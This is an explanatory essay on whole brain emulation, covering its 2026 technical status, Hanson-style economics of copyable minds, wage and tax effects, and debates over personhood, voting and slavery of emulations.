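# Conflict between biological humans and emulated minds: social tension, attacks on data centres, and private security

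## What an emulated mind is, and the society that would follow

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for running a particular person's mind as software. Technicians would scan a human brain finely enough to record its cells and their connections, programmers would model how those parts interact, and a computer would run the model. If it worked, the running program, called an emulation, would have that person's memories, opinions and skills. Nobody has done this with a human or mouse brain. Economists and philosophers have written about the possible consequences for decades, mostly for work and economic growth, sometimes calling emulations "uploads" or "ems". A smaller part of that writing is about whether emulations and biological humans, people whose minds run on living brains, could share a world without fighting over it.

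### From a brain to a program

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps in the order laboratories would have to do them. Neuroscientists first record how neurons of each type respond to their inputs in living brains. Technicians then fix a dead brain chemically, cut it into slices some tens of nanometres thick and image every slice under an electron microscope. This process destroys the brain. Software maps the connections by tracing each neuron from slice to slice, and human proofreaders correct its mistakes. Finally, programmers represent every neuron with equations, connect the neurons according to the map and run the model in tiny time steps. They feed it sights and sounds from a real or simulated body and turn its output into movement or speech.

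Emulating a brain requires an accurate account of its small parts, including how connections strengthen and fade as a person learns, but not a theory of how the brain produces grief or grammar. Similarly, a programmer can move an old accounting package to a new computer by writing software that executes its instructions faithfully, without knowing any accounting. The account of how connections change is still mostly missing. Current models tend to hold the connections fixed, and a human emulation built that way might behave plausibly for some minutes but could form no new memories. If the learning rules were slightly wrong, the emulation might resemble the original person on a long course of some drug.

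Zanichelli and colleagues call a model a simulation if it only matches the original's outputs, and an emulation if it produces them from the same internal causes, at some chosen level of detail. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. If asked about a childhood event that the diary omits, it will probably invent something plausible, whereas an emulation would find the memory or report that there is none. The distinction matters for any dispute about rights or property, because a convincing imitation of a dead person has a much weaker claim to that person's property than an emulation does.

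### A person who is also a file

Anyone with an emulation's file and a spare computer can make a copy. The copy and the original start with identical memories and diverge as their experiences differ. All the emulations descended from one scanned person make up a copy family. Raising and training a human worker or soldier takes about twenty years, but a copy family needs only hardware to add a member, so it can grow as fast as factories make computers.

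An emulation's speed can also be adjusted. In *The Age of Em* (2016), the fullest account of such a society, the economist Robin Hanson expects the cost of running an emulation to rise in proportion to its speed over a very wide range. Running ten times faster costs about ten times as much per hour, so a given amount of thinking costs about the same at either speed. Subjective time, the time a mind experiences, can therefore differ greatly from calendar time. If a parliament of biological humans takes a week over a bill, an emulation running at 1,000 times human speed experiences a wait of about nineteen years.

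Blowing up the machine that runs an emulation would destroy almost none of that person's life if a recent backup is stored in another building and somebody will pay to run it. Hanson estimates that emulations could afford to save a copy every five subjective minutes, which is every 0.3 seconds of real time at 1,000 times human speed.

Deletion, on the other hand, is easy, attracts little notice and leaves no body. Hanson expects most emulations to be short-lived copies that do a task lasting a few hours and then end or retire. He thinks emulations would see such an ending less as death than as a part of their lives they choose not to remember. This is a guess about psychology, and an important one, because a copy who agreed to the arrangement may feel differently a few hours later.

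In practice, whoever controls the computer holds all of these powers. An emulation always runs on hardware that somebody owns, and Hanson's emulations rent theirs. A landlord can evict a biological tenant, but an emulation's landlord could also pause, slow down, duplicate or erase it. Hanson also expects most emulations to dread the theft of their files, because a thief could enslave or torture the stolen copy without the original knowing.

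### Hanson's picture

Hanson assumes that emulations are cheap and then applies textbook economics, physics and social science to one aspect of life after another. The resulting scenario isn't based on data about any actual emulation, but he works out how its parts fit together in more detail than anyone else has attempted.

In Hanson's scenario, most emulations live in a few dense, hot cities. They crowd together because signals take time to travel. Two minds running at 1,000 times human speed, which Hanson takes as typical, must be within about 15 kilometres of each other to meet naturally in virtual reality. Cooling pipes fill roughly half of a city's volume. Having so much hardware in so few places makes the cities obvious targets. The inhabitants spend most of their waking hours working in virtual offices, for wages close to the cost of the machines they run on. The economy doubles every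 few weeks.

In *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), an interview with MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, Hanson said that most emulated minds would be copies of the "best few hundred humans". In his book, most wages go to the thousand most productive copy families. Either way, nearly all of the eight billion people alive would have no copy of themselves in the new economy.

Biological humans live at the margins of this society. They lose their jobs and retire. Collectively they are rich and getting richer, because they own capital in an economy that is growing extraordinarily fast, and the emulations leave them most of the Earth's surface, "at least for a while". But Hanson's advice to hold assets or insurance against this future implies that individuals with neither would be in trouble.

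He thinks the whole period might last only a year or two of calendar time, which a typical emulation would experience as one or two thousand years. Emulations who grow too inflexible to compete would retire to slower, cheaper speeds and then depend, as biological humans do, on the fast society around them staying stable. A conflict would therefore not necessarily set all emulations against all humans, because a retired emulation may have more in common with a biological pensioner than with its own working copies.

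Hanson generally assumes competitive markets and little regulation. He grants that strong worldwide control of copying could prevent the outcome he describes, but doubts that governments could carry out the surveillance this would require. Biological voters who foresaw this future would presumably try to prevent it, and his scenario describes a world in which they failed or did not try.

### Where the technology stands in 2026

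The largest complete brain map is of a fruit fly. MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (3 September 2026) reports 166,700 neurons in the brain and nerve cord of one male. The reconstruction took 44 person-years of work, even with AI doing much of the tracing. *Google Mapped a Fruit Fly's Brain* (Gil, 2026) quotes Google's count of 125 million connections. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly half a million times as many as the fly.

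Researchers have so far imaged only samples of mammalian brain at the necessary resolution. The human sample is about one cubic millimetre of cortex, in which Zanichelli and colleagues count 104 fully proofread neurons out of some 16,000. The estimated cost per neuron has fallen quickly, from $16,500 for the first worm map to about $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish. At $100 a neuron, a human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion. One 2026 estimate puts the imaging at a few billion dollars, using microscopes that work on chemically swollen tissue and leaving the proofreading to AI. Even at that price, the first customers would be states, very large firms and a handful of billionaires, and they would initially own whatever the scan produced.

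A map of a brain's wiring is also far from an emulated mind. The wiring of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons, has been public since 1986, but nobody has yet built a faithful emulation of the worm. Work on the fly has gone further than one might expect. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a model of about 140,000 fly neurons steering a simulated body, which follows a taste trail, stops to clean virtual dust off its antennae, and eats. The company acknowledges that it took shortcuts and that the model has almost no learning, hunger or hormones. Engineers separately trained the controllers that make the body walk to imitate real flies, and chose by hand how strongly a given neuron should turn the body.

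The body may be a large omission. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new 'embodied' connectome reveals* covers a map of how the fly's nervous system connects with the rest of its body, published in *Nature* in June 2026. The results challenge the idea that the brain controls behaviour centrally. If something similar is true of people, a scan of the head alone would miss part of what makes them act as they do. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports a plan to train a model of the human brain on five years of new data, along with doubts about whether the plan is feasible or useful. A model trained to reproduce recordings could easily be a simulation in the sense above.

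Even if somebody had the scan and the learning rules today, running one emulation at about human speed would take 10,000 to 40,000 H100-equivalents, according to a 2026 estimate that builds on Zanichelli and colleagues' figures for neurons and synapses. (The H100 is an Nvidia data-centre chip from 2022.) At $2 per chip per hour, that would cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour. Most of the chips are needed for their memory, because the machine has to hold the state of some 170 trillion synapses. One forecast puts the world's stock of AI chips at about 40 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, which would support about 2,000 emulations at the middle figure of 20,000 chips each.

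The lower figure would have to fall a thousandfold to match a biological worker who earns $20 an hour. That is about ten halvings, or twelve from the upper figure. If the cost halved every two years, this would take twenty to twenty-four years. Better software could shorten the wait, and slower progress in chips could lengthen it.

Hanson's speeds look harder to reach than his prices. The estimate assumes a model that advances in steps of a tenth of a millisecond, and all the chips must exchange results at the end of each step. At five times human speed, each step lasts 20 microseconds, and calculation takes about 11 of them. At 1,000 times human speed, each step would last a tenth of a microsecond, in which light travels 30 metres. No data centre built from today's parts could do this. It would take compact, purpose-built hardware, which is what Hanson assumes.

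Forecasts of when emulation will arrive are uncertain. In *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, Sandberg (2014) drew 100,000 random scenarios for computing power, scanning and neuroscience and found a 50 per cent chance of emulation before 2064, if it ever arrives. He warns that the result largely restates his own guesses. The model is more useful for showing how emulation might arrive. In 56 per cent of scenarios, computing power is the last obstacle, and society gets a long warning, with emulated animals first and then a few slow, expensive humans. In 35 per cent, the last obstacle is neuroscience. Computers may by then have been fast enough for years, and a single discovery could let their owners run great numbers of emulations, or very fast ones, almost at once. Society would then have to settle questions of law and ownership after the emulations had arrived.

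### If other AI comes first

*Whole brain emulation*, a profile by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes emulation as likely this century "unless other forms of AI are created first". That exception is a large one, because as of late 2026 AI systems not based on brain scans do a wide range of skilled intellectual work, while the best brain models can only steer a fly. Progress so far has gone against Hanson's 2016 assumption that other AI would be less than halfway to human ability when emulations arrived.

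Many who study the question conclude that emulation will come too late to matter, and the economic case for this view is strong. The 20,000 chips that would run one emulated person could instead run between 1,250 and 2,500 copies of a leading AI model. An employer who only wants the work done has no reason to choose the emulation. The thousandfold fall in price does not help much, because cheaper chips also make the AI cheaper.

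Besides employers, customers for emulation could include people who want to be scanned in order to go on living, or who would pay to keep a particular parent or founder around. No other AI is a substitute for that. Governments might also halt other AI as too dangerous but permit emulation. Advanced AI would speed up the research, and according to the cost estimate, human emulation could follow human-level AI by as little as six months on very optimistic assumptions, and more realistically by over a year. Emulations could therefore still arrive after other advanced AI. Competition over wages would then matter less, but the disputes over who owns an emulation, whether it votes and whether it inherits would be much the same. The balance of force would change, because AI systems stronger than either humans or emulations, or the people who controlled those systems, could decide any fight.

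The conflicts that Hanson and others discuss would mostly arise in a narrower kind of post-emulation society, where emulations are cheap enough to exist in large numbers, biological humans are still alive and still have considerable wealth, and no other kind of AI is powerful enough to settle disputes between them. Based on the evidence as of 2026, this is not the most likely future.

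## Competition for wages, capital and computing power

In such a society, biological humans would probably feel the competition first in their pay. Hanson explained why in a 1994 article for the magazine Extropy, using little more than supply and demand.

### How copying drives down pay

Hanson imagines an emulated contract lawyer who has no strong feelings about whether more people like her exist. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her. She would keep her spouse, job and possessions, and the copy would start with only her memories and skills. She might well agree if she thinks the copy would find its life worth living. That depends on whether a contract lawyer's pay covers the cost of the copy's computer and the minimum comfort she would insist on.

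A copy that starts with nothing can borrow the price of its hardware and repay the loan out of earnings, if pay is well above the minimum. Suppose a machine, its power and its cooling cost $4 an hour, and contract lawyers earn $100. That leaves $96 an hour for the first copy and its lender to divide, so lenders will fund a second copy and eventually a thousandth. Each one adds to the supply of contract lawyers, and pay falls. Another copy is still worth making at $50 an hour, and perhaps at $10. Copying stops when pay reaches the lowest level at which anyone who can do the job will still agree to be copied again. By then there are more contract lawyers than ever, a large share of them copies of one person, and many of the original lawyers are out of work.

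The same would happen a little later in trades without an emulated member. A copy family could borrow money to train one member and then copy the trained one, much as a software company spends heavily to produce the first copy of a program and almost nothing on the next million.

The wage floor would also fall, because the people willing to work for the least would be copied the most, and lenders would seek them out as safe borrowers. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects almost all wages to be within about a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities once 1,000 scanned people are competing for jobs. For the lawyer, that means at most $16 an hour.

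Hanson points out that emulations on such pay need not be hungry, cold or ill, and that nearly all animals and most humans before the last few centuries also lived at subsistence. The economics site Econlib (2016) replied that no middle-class parent would take comfort from hearing this about their child. Biological humans would be worse off than the historical comparison suggests, because a wage that covers an emulation's needs wouldn't cover a human's. Barnett (2025) explains in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* that when only humans work, wages can't stay below the price of food for long, because workers die and the survivors become scarce. Once machines can do all the same jobs, the lower limit on wages depends on what the machines need, and human pay could stay too low to live on indefinitely. Barnett puts the chance of this at about one in three within 20 years and two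 in three within 100. He is writing about AI in general, and he stresses that people with other income could still live well.

### Whether the premises hold

The argument depends on only a few people being willing to be copied for low pay. A thousand scans would require one person in eight million. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) writes that we can safely assume at least some people alive now would upload and make many copies of themselves. In *Superintelligence 18*, an online reading group's discussion of Bostrom's later book, one commenter suggested that egoists who don't identify with their copies would consent with hardly any assurances about what happens to the copies.

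The original consents to being copied, but the copy has to do the work, and it may not work very hard if it wakes up to a debt and a twelve-hour day. Lenders would therefore look for people whose earlier copies had kept their promises. I expect this would considerably reduce the number of people they would lend to, though some would still qualify.

Open lending would speed up copying but have little effect on where it stops. Hanson grants that such lending would require the law to allow some unusual contracts, such as loans to a whole copy family, or a refusal to lend to anyone whose copy has deliberately defaulted. Without these contracts, a family could still save for its next machine out of the last copy's pay. The loan market would determine who collects the difference between $100 and $4 as wages fall. If ordinary people can buy shares in the lenders, some of it goes to them.

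The assumption that nothing effectively limits copying looks weaker. Bostrom agrees with Hanson that limits would have to be worldwide, since a state that restricted copying would fall behind others that didn't. A ban in one country would also do little to protect its contract lawyers if clients could send their documents abroad.

Hanson's doubts about surveillance may be overdone, though, because emulations would be harder to hide than ordinary software. At the 2026 estimate of 20,000 chips per mind, nobody could run one in secret. After the thousandfold fall in cost that would make emulations competitive with human workers, each mind would need the equivalent of 20 chips, and a criminal could keep a few copies in a back room. Millions of copies would affect a trade's wages in a way that a few would not, but their electricity use would be hard to disguise. A government that missed much illegal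 copying might still protect most people's pay, if neighbouring governments were also policing it.

Employers might not want emulations at all when other AI can do so much. Hanson told The Jim Rutt Show, a podcast, that emulations needn't be best at everything. If they outcompete other AI in a substantial fraction of jobs, he said, his scenario applies to those jobs. Given how capable AI is in 2026, even a substantial fraction is a lot to assume.

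### Why total wealth would still rise

A lawyer who loses a $100 job to a copy that charges $4 is worse off, but the client still gets the work done and has $96 to spend on something else. Cheap labour also makes many things affordable for the first time. The new output goes to customers, lenders, and the owners of machines, land and firms.

How far pay falls depends on what grows along with the workforce. Barnett uses a standard formula for output,

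Y = A · Lᵃ · Kᵇ · Wᶜ,

where L is labour, K is capital such as factories and railways, W is land, and A is the level of technology. The exponents add up to 1, and each equals the share of income going to that input. In a competitive market, a worker's pay is what one more worker adds to output, which here is aY/L. Take 60 per cent for labour, 35 for capital and 5 for land. These are plausible values: Trammell, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, gives a historical range of 20 to 40 per cent for capital in rich countries and about 5 per cent worldwide for natural resources.

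If emulations multiply the workforce by 100 and nothing else changes, pay falls to 16 per cent of its old level. If capital also grows a hundredfold and only land stays fixed, pay falls to 79 per cent, and better technology could easily make up the difference. The early risk to wages is therefore that emulations multiply faster than the capital they work with. Barnett thinks this plausible, since the world's computing power doubles every few years while doubling the American railway network would be a monumental job. Later, scarce land could hold wages down. The formula fixes land's share of income at 5 per cent, but Trammell presumes that it would eventually approach 100 per cent if solar panels and robot factories filled the planet.

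Restrepo's *We Won't be Missed* (2025) is more optimistic about wages but more pessimistic about labour's share of income. In the model, computers can do every kind of work, and the supply of computing power grows without limit. A worker's wage settles at or below the value of the computing power needed to replace that worker. Because computing power keeps growing and the number of human brains doesn't, labour's share of income shrinks towards zero and nearly all income goes to the owners of computers.

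Yet in this model, total wages never fall below their level before the machines came. If a small group of workers could raise the economy's total output by separating from the rest of the economy and producing things in the old way, a competitive market would already have arranged it. The workers must therefore add at least as much in the wider economy as they could separately, and their wages equal what they add.

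Restrepo's proof assumes that computing power and human skill are the only scarce inputs. If a group of people with a separate economy also needs farmland, it has to outbid the data centres for it, and wages can fall. Restrepo notes that wages and the returns to land combined would still rise. A farmer who owns the farm would receive both, but a tenant could earn less and pay more rent.

Unlike Restrepo, Hanson expects the wage share of income to rise, because he counts the pay of emulations as wages. But emulations would spend most of their pay on hardware rental, power and cooling, so that money would go to the owners of the hardware and the power and cooling systems.

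### What $20,000 would become

Hanson concluded in 1994 that most people who never uploaded could stop working and still get richer if they owned a bit of everything, including the firms that lend to emulations. He suggested that people trade fractions of their future wages for shares in mutual funds.

On The Jim Rutt Show, Hanson guessed that an emulation economy would double about every month, compared with every 15 years now. If a biological human had $20,000 in a fund that owned a slice of the whole economy and kept pace with it, her money would double twelve times in a year, growing 4,096-fold to about $82 million. A neighbour with the same job but no savings would see his pay fall to whatever an emulation gets. At $4 an hour, he would earn $160 for a forty-hour week.

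Assuming that the fund keeps pace with the economy is optimistic. New machines need new investors, whose shares dilute the old ones, and Hanson himself expects the human fraction of wealth to fall. If the fund doubled only every two months, she would end up with $1.28 million, and her share of the economy would fall to a sixty-fourth of what it was. The fund might also miss the best investments. Trammell reports that private companies, which small investors mostly can't buy into, have grown from 8 to 19 per cent of American corporate capital since 2000. Taxes are a smaller threat. If the fund doubled every month, a monthly levy of 5 per cent of the holding would still leave about $44 million.

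Rising prices could hurt her much more. Suppose she needs $1,500 a month for rent and food, but land and energy become so scarce that these costs double every month along with the economy. Her fund would then run out in the fourteenth month, just as it would if neither the fund nor prices had grown. After eight months she would have about $2 million but no better housing. If her costs stayed near $1,500, she could easily pay them out of the fund's growth.

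Many people would start with little or no capital. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or negative wealth, according to Trammell, and 42 per cent owned no shares in 2022. The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. It is 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth, and over 0.9 for publicly traded shares.

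A house, the main asset of many people who aren't rich, would be a poor substitute for shares. Most of its value comes from an ageing building or from being near other people's jobs. The price of the median American house would buy over 400 acres of pasture in Montana, which might be useful land for robot factories.

Bostrom has described a future in which most humans are "idle rentiers", very poor and living off small savings or state payments. The introduction to *Superintelligence 18* calls this unlikely because humans with some capital would do quite well if nobody took it from them and their own population didn't grow too fast. Both outcomes could occur for different people living in the same place.

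### What both sides need, and what only one side needs

Ulrich's *An Ecosystem for Emulated Minds* lists the minimum requirements of an emulated population: electricity, materials for hardware, and surroundings that won't melt or crush the chips. Biological humans need most of these for their own machines, and much else as well.

| Resource | Use by emulations | Use by biological humans |
|---|---|---|
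| Electricity | Running and cooling their hardware | Homes, transport, farms and industry |
| Cooling | Carrying heat out of dense cities | A climate fit for people and crops |
| Land | Sites for cities, power plants and factories | Housing and farming |
| Chips and their materials | Every additional mind, or a faster one | Computers, medical equipment, other AI |
| Food and drinking water | None | Daily |
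| Breathable air | None | Constantly |

Emulations would take up very little floor space. In a 1994 article, Hanson imagines emulations with bodies 7 millimetres tall, each drawing about 16 watts, and puts billions of them in one high-rise. A billion would need 16 gigawatts, about the output of sixteen large nuclear reactors, and the building would have to shed all that power as heat. In *The Age of Em*, emulations spend about as much on energy and cooling as on hardware. Competition for land would therefore be mostly over places to generate power and release heat.

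In Barnett's long-run scenario, a large enough machine population bids up the price of land, including farmland, until biological humans' wages no longer buy enough food. This could happen without anyone intending harm. Emulations also have less reason to pay for clean air, since they don't breathe. Ulrich notes that emulations living entirely in virtual worlds might have little interest in controlling the natural environment beyond what keeps their machines running.

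Ulrich hopes emulations would mine asteroids and build solar arrays to avoid competing with their biological neighbours. That is hard to believe at the speeds Hanson describes. For an emulation running 1,000 times faster than a brain, a two-year trip to an asteroid takes 2,000 subjective years, and Hanson expects such delays to greatly discourage space travel. Slow emulations might still make the trip, but fast ones would want their power nearby.

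### Taxing the copies

Hanson wrote in 1994 that if voters insist on doing something, politicians should tax emulations and copying rather than ban them, and give the money to the people who would otherwise lose. Wealth would grow more slowly than with no tax but faster than with no emulations, so in principle there would be enough to leave almost everyone better off.

He warned in a footnote that, if each copy counts as a person, this would tax the poor to pay the relatively rich. A retired biological human with a house and a pension would live partly off workers who own nothing. If wealth is counted by family instead, a hundred thousand copies with $1,000 each have $100 million together, far more than a biological household of four with $4 million. A tax that redistributes wealth from richer families to poorer ones would therefore take from people with $1,000 and give to people with $1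 million.

I think the footnote is only half right about who would bear the cost of a tax. Emulations living at subsistence have no money to spare. If running a copy costs $4 an hour and everyone expects a tax of $1, nobody makes a copy unless the job pays $5. There are then fewer copies and customers pay more, but the copies who do exist live about as well as before. If the tax came as a surprise, copies earning $4 could not pay it, and their landlords would switch them off. Hanson warns in his article that especially heavy taxes on emulations would be unwise, because segregated and badly treated groups are the ones that revolt.

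Bostrom points out that if every emulation could claim a guaranteed minimum income and copy itself freely, the number of claimants could double in days and any government would very quickly go bankrupt. One participant in *Superintelligence 18* proposed a single basic income per copy family, which would have to support every member the family chose to create. Others asked what would happen to a copy who had changed and wanted to leave. Every departure would create a new family with a new claim, so the proposer suggested an annual quota on departures, tied to economic growth, which someone would have to enforce on copies who wanted to leave.

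Hanson doubted that governments would manage to pass even a sensible tax. They would have to work out who the losers were, and they have often missed deals that would have benefited everyone. He also expected some people to fail to diversify and then demand that politicians fix the mistake.

Economists working on advanced AI have since reached similar remedies through different reasoning. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) consider an economy where autonomous AI systems produce most goods and services and consume a growing share of them, so taxes on wages and human spending raise too little. They examine how much of the machines' growing capital to take for human use now and how much to leave to grow. In a simple version, the best annual tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, usually put at around 4 per cent. If capital grew at Hanson's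 pace, a 4 per cent levy at the end of the first year would collect 164 times the capital stock that existed at the start. The calculation counts only benefits to humans, which is harder to defend if the taxpayers are emulated minds that count as people.

In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) compare a wide range of redistribution proposals. They expect physical capital, including computers and robots, to become the main bottleneck and its owners to receive nearly all income, so only policies that spread its ownership or its returns would keep reducing inequality. One is universal basic capital, which gives everyone an ownership stake. Another is a universal basic income that is funded by a tax on capital income and rises with that income.

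In an emulation economy, timing would matter a great deal. Giving each of eight billion people a $1,000 stake at the outset would cost $8 trillion, and if the stakes doubled in value every month, each would be worth about $4 million a year later. But people could sell their shares in the first week. Trammell warns that in an automated economy a family that spends its fortune could almost never recover, and suggests that the state might have to limit how fast people can spend.

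Governments can wait to see who loses out before they impose a tax, but by then the capital may have moved abroad. In Trammell's example, an investor has equal amounts in two countries and one of them raises its tax. At a 100 per cent annual return, an investor who put all new investment in the other country would have twice as much there within a year. If capital doubled monthly, that would take about a month. A copy tax would therefore need agreement among nearly every country able to power and cool a data centre. Limiting copies would need much the same agreement, and Hanson assumes in his scenario that the world doesn't have it. Shares bought beforehand don't require a common tax rate, but the country where the machines end up must continue to honour them.

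## Who counts, who votes and who may be owned

Whether a country keeps honouring its pensioners' shares depends on who writes its laws and why people obey them. People obey partly out of fear and habit, and partly because they accept that a rule or a ruler has a right to their obedience. That acceptance is legitimacy. A mugger has power without legitimacy, because his victim hands over the wallet but feels no duty to do so. Legitimacy also differs from moral status, which *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) defines as mattering, at least to some degree, for one's own sake. A baby has moral status but no vote, and nobody thinks this makes the government illegitimate, but the case of an emulated adult is less clear.

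### Is an emulation a person?

Suppose a retired teacher has her brain scanned and dies in the process. The emulation remembers her pupils, recognises her daughter and wants her house back. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) suggest that two beings have the same moral status if they function alike and have the same conscious experience, whatever they run on and however they came to exist. The argument then depends on whether the emulation has any experience. Bostrom and Shulman think that a sufficiently faithful one would, and that the teacher would survive the change much as people survive a coma.

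Bryan Caplan (2016), an economist and colleague of Hanson's, doubts that emulations would be conscious and thinks they would feel no more pain than paper in a shredder. One of his readers asked which part of the brain the programmers would have to leave out to get that result. The question is a good one because the emulation would insist that she was conscious, and her claim would have the same internal causes as the teacher's.

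*Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) reports a survey of 67 people conducted in February and March 2025. They included 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, 7 professional forecasters and 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics. The median participant gave an 88 per cent chance that a brain simulation could in principle have subjective experience, compared with 70 per cent for a machine-learning system. A particular emulation might still lack subjective experience because of a flaw in the scan or the model. The median estimate of the chance that the first digital mind would be a brain simulation was 15 per cent.

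The participants also forecast public opinion, assuming that the first digital mind was a machine-learning system built by 2040. The median forecasts for ten years after its creation were that 60 per cent of citizens would believe that digital minds exist, 50 per cent would want to protect them from harm, and 30 per cent would want to give them civil rights such as self-ownership. Participants gave a median 37.5 per cent chance that digital minds' rights would be among the five most contentious issues in American politics. About 50 of the 67 participants answered these questions, and Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably has too many people who already found digital minds plausible or important.

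These forecasts could be too low for emulations, who would have names, biographies and relatives to speak up for them. Caplan, in *Robin's Turing Test*, instead expects people to treat emulations worse than they treat other mammals, and about as they treat video game characters, because sympathy disappears once people learn that something human-looking is a machine inside. His evidence is the plots of *The Twilight Zone*, but the show's viewers had no emulated relatives.

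If the law sides with the doubters, the teacher's daughter inherits the house, and deleting the emulation is at most property damage. Copying the emulation without permission is then copyright infringement, though believers would consider it kidnapping. If the law sides with the believers, the daughter loses her inheritance to an emulation she may regard as just a very good recording.

### Copying the electorate

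Suppose a city of a million voters splits 52 to 48. The losing candidate is 40,000 votes behind, and one of her supporters is an emulation who is happy to let her copy him. Each copy is an adult with political opinions. If a copy costs $4 an hour to run, 40,001 of them cost $1.6 million for a ten-hour polling day, or about $13,000 if each runs only for the five minutes it takes to vote. Her opponent can do the same, so whoever can rent more computers wins the election. Nobody could do this with 2026 hardware.

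The result could be much the same without cheating. If the city starts with a thousand emulations and employers double their number every month, the emulations outnumber a million biological residents after ten months. Shulman and Bostrom point out that ordinary democratic principles would then give the emulations control over benefits and property law. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, a society has to either change one person, one vote or regulate the production of such minds.

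One possible change is to give each copy family a single vote. Shulman and Bostrom suggest something close to this, requiring anyone who makes duplicates to share a vote with them. A person with nine copies would have a tenth of a vote, as would each copy, so a candidate would gain nothing by copying. But the thousand or so families who do most of the work in Hanson's economy would have a thousand votes against eight billion human votes, however many members they had. A copy who had spent 300 subjective years in another trade and disagreed with her relatives about everything would have almost no say. A thief who ran 999 copies of a stolen file would cut his victim's vote to a thousandth. Bostrom and Shulman would let the law limit the political power of illegally made copies, which would protect the victim but penalize copies who had no choice about being made.

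A waiting period would stop candidates from creating voters on polling day. Humans usually wait eighteen years. If an emulation running at 1,000 times human speed had to wait eighteen calendar years, it would live through 18,000 subjective years, and Hanson's whole era would be over before it could vote. If it had to wait eighteen subjective years, it could vote in less than seven days. Keeping a copy idle for eighteen subjective years at $4 an hour would cost about $630,000, so the candidate's 40,001 votes would cost her some $25 billion. That would deter most candidates, but not an employer whose copies earn enough to cover their costs while they wait. Counting subjective years would also make a retired emulation running at a tenth of human speed wait 180 calendar years, and copies who exist for only a few hours' work would never vote.

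Votes could also carry different weights. A constitution might reserve half the seats in parliament for biological humans and half for emulations. In a city of one million biological humans and nine million emulations, a biological human's vote would then count nine times as much as an emulation's, and a person who became an emulation would lose eight-ninths of their voting power. There is some case for weighting votes by speed instead, since an emulation running at 1,000 times human speed would live under a four-year government for 4,000 subjective years. But running faster costs more money, so the rich would have the most votes.

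Limiting the number of copies would let every existing adult keep an equal vote. Shulman and Bostrom defend such limits with a thought experiment in which humans can make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a reactor. Societies would then probably ration permits, or require would-be parents to deposit enough money to support the child. If those rules would be fair to humans, similar ones would be fair to emulations. People who want copies and can't have them lose a real liberty, but that seems a smaller wrong than giving an existing adult a millionth of a vote.

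This seems the least unjust of the fixes, but it has to start before emulations are a majority, and the state has to know what every large computer is running. Bostrom and Shulman suggest sending a digital inspector that reports any crime and then deletes its memory of the visit. An emulation who did this job would lose the part of her life she spent on each inspection.

### Whether owners would keep slaves

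Caplan expects a large majority of emulations to be "effectively slaves with little human personality". He argues that most people wouldn't see them as human, so the law wouldn't treat them as human either. Biological humans would at first decide whose brains to copy and what conditions the copies woke up in, and without moral or legal barriers they would decide out of self-interest. In his view, the only selfish reason not to enslave workers is that employers don't know what each worker can do. With emulations, they could find out by running a few dozen copies with life-or-death incentives, then hold every later copy to the same standard under threat of pain. If they had picked docile people to copy, they would have little reason to fear an organised rebellion.

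Hanson, in *The Future of Slavery*, replies that the rights to control a person's pain, actions and income are separate, and that owners have combined them in different ways. Full control, with frequent threats of pain, suits rowing a galley or picking cotton. In complex jobs, owners more often let slaves manage the details and keep some of what they earned. Other owners let slaves choose their own work and lodgings in return for a fixed payment or a share of their income. Hanson expects most emulations to have complex jobs, where full control works badly because it hurts motivation and invites sabotage. He thinks an employer in those jobs would do about as well holding a worker's debt as owning the worker.

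Hanson also argues that slaves were usually a minority even where slavery was common, and puts them at about 10 per cent in the Roman Empire and the American South. Hansen (2016), in *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, corrects the American figure to at least 25 per cent of the population in Tennessee and as much as 57 per cent in South Carolina. Hansen adds that the South had well-developed credit markets, which financed the purchase of slaves. A lack of credit therefore can't easily explain why owners there didn't convert slavery into debt. That leaves the explanation Hanson found more plausible, that full control was especially productive on plantations.

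Hanson argues in *Caplan Debate Status* that, because scanning destroys the brain, the first people scanned either volunteered expecting decent treatment or were killed against their will. This protects the first emulation better than later copies. Hanson concedes that if the law allowed slavery, copies of one productive slave could fill a whole sector.

The two also disagree about how well pain motivates skilled workers. Hanson takes its rarity in modern workplaces as a sign that it motivates them poorly. Caplan answers that employers avoid it because free workers would quit, whereas fear of execution powerfully motivated Stalin's nuclear scientists, who couldn't quit.

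*The Economics of Labor Coercion* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2009) gives Caplan some support. In its model, an employer can spend money on "guns", meaning guards, confiscated papers, friendly courts and anything else that makes refusing a job worse for the worker. Coercion in the model makes people work harder and always lowers total welfare, but employers still use it because it saves them from paying for the effort. So slavery could persist even if society would be richer without it. Employers use the most coercion on workers with the worst alternatives, and an emulation whose landlord controls its computer has very poor alternatives.

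In the model, abundant labour has mixed effects on coercion. It lowers the price of what workers produce, so employers gain less by forcing extra effort out of them. But it also worsens workers' alternatives and gives employers more people to use the guns they have bought on.

The model also supports Hanson somewhat, since it predicts less coercion where workers must invest in skills specific to one employer. Fenoaltea (1984), in *Slavery and Supervision in Comparative Perspective*, similarly distinguishes work that mainly takes effort, where pain can be effective, from work that takes care, where ordinary rewards do better. Supervision would be difficult too. A biological owner who checked once a day on an emulation running at 1,000 times human speed would see it once every 2.7 subjective years. Peter McCluskey, commenting on Caplan's post, compared this to supervising sailors on the longest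 voyages of past centuries. Owners would need fast managers, and he expects emulated managers to sympathise with emulated staff.

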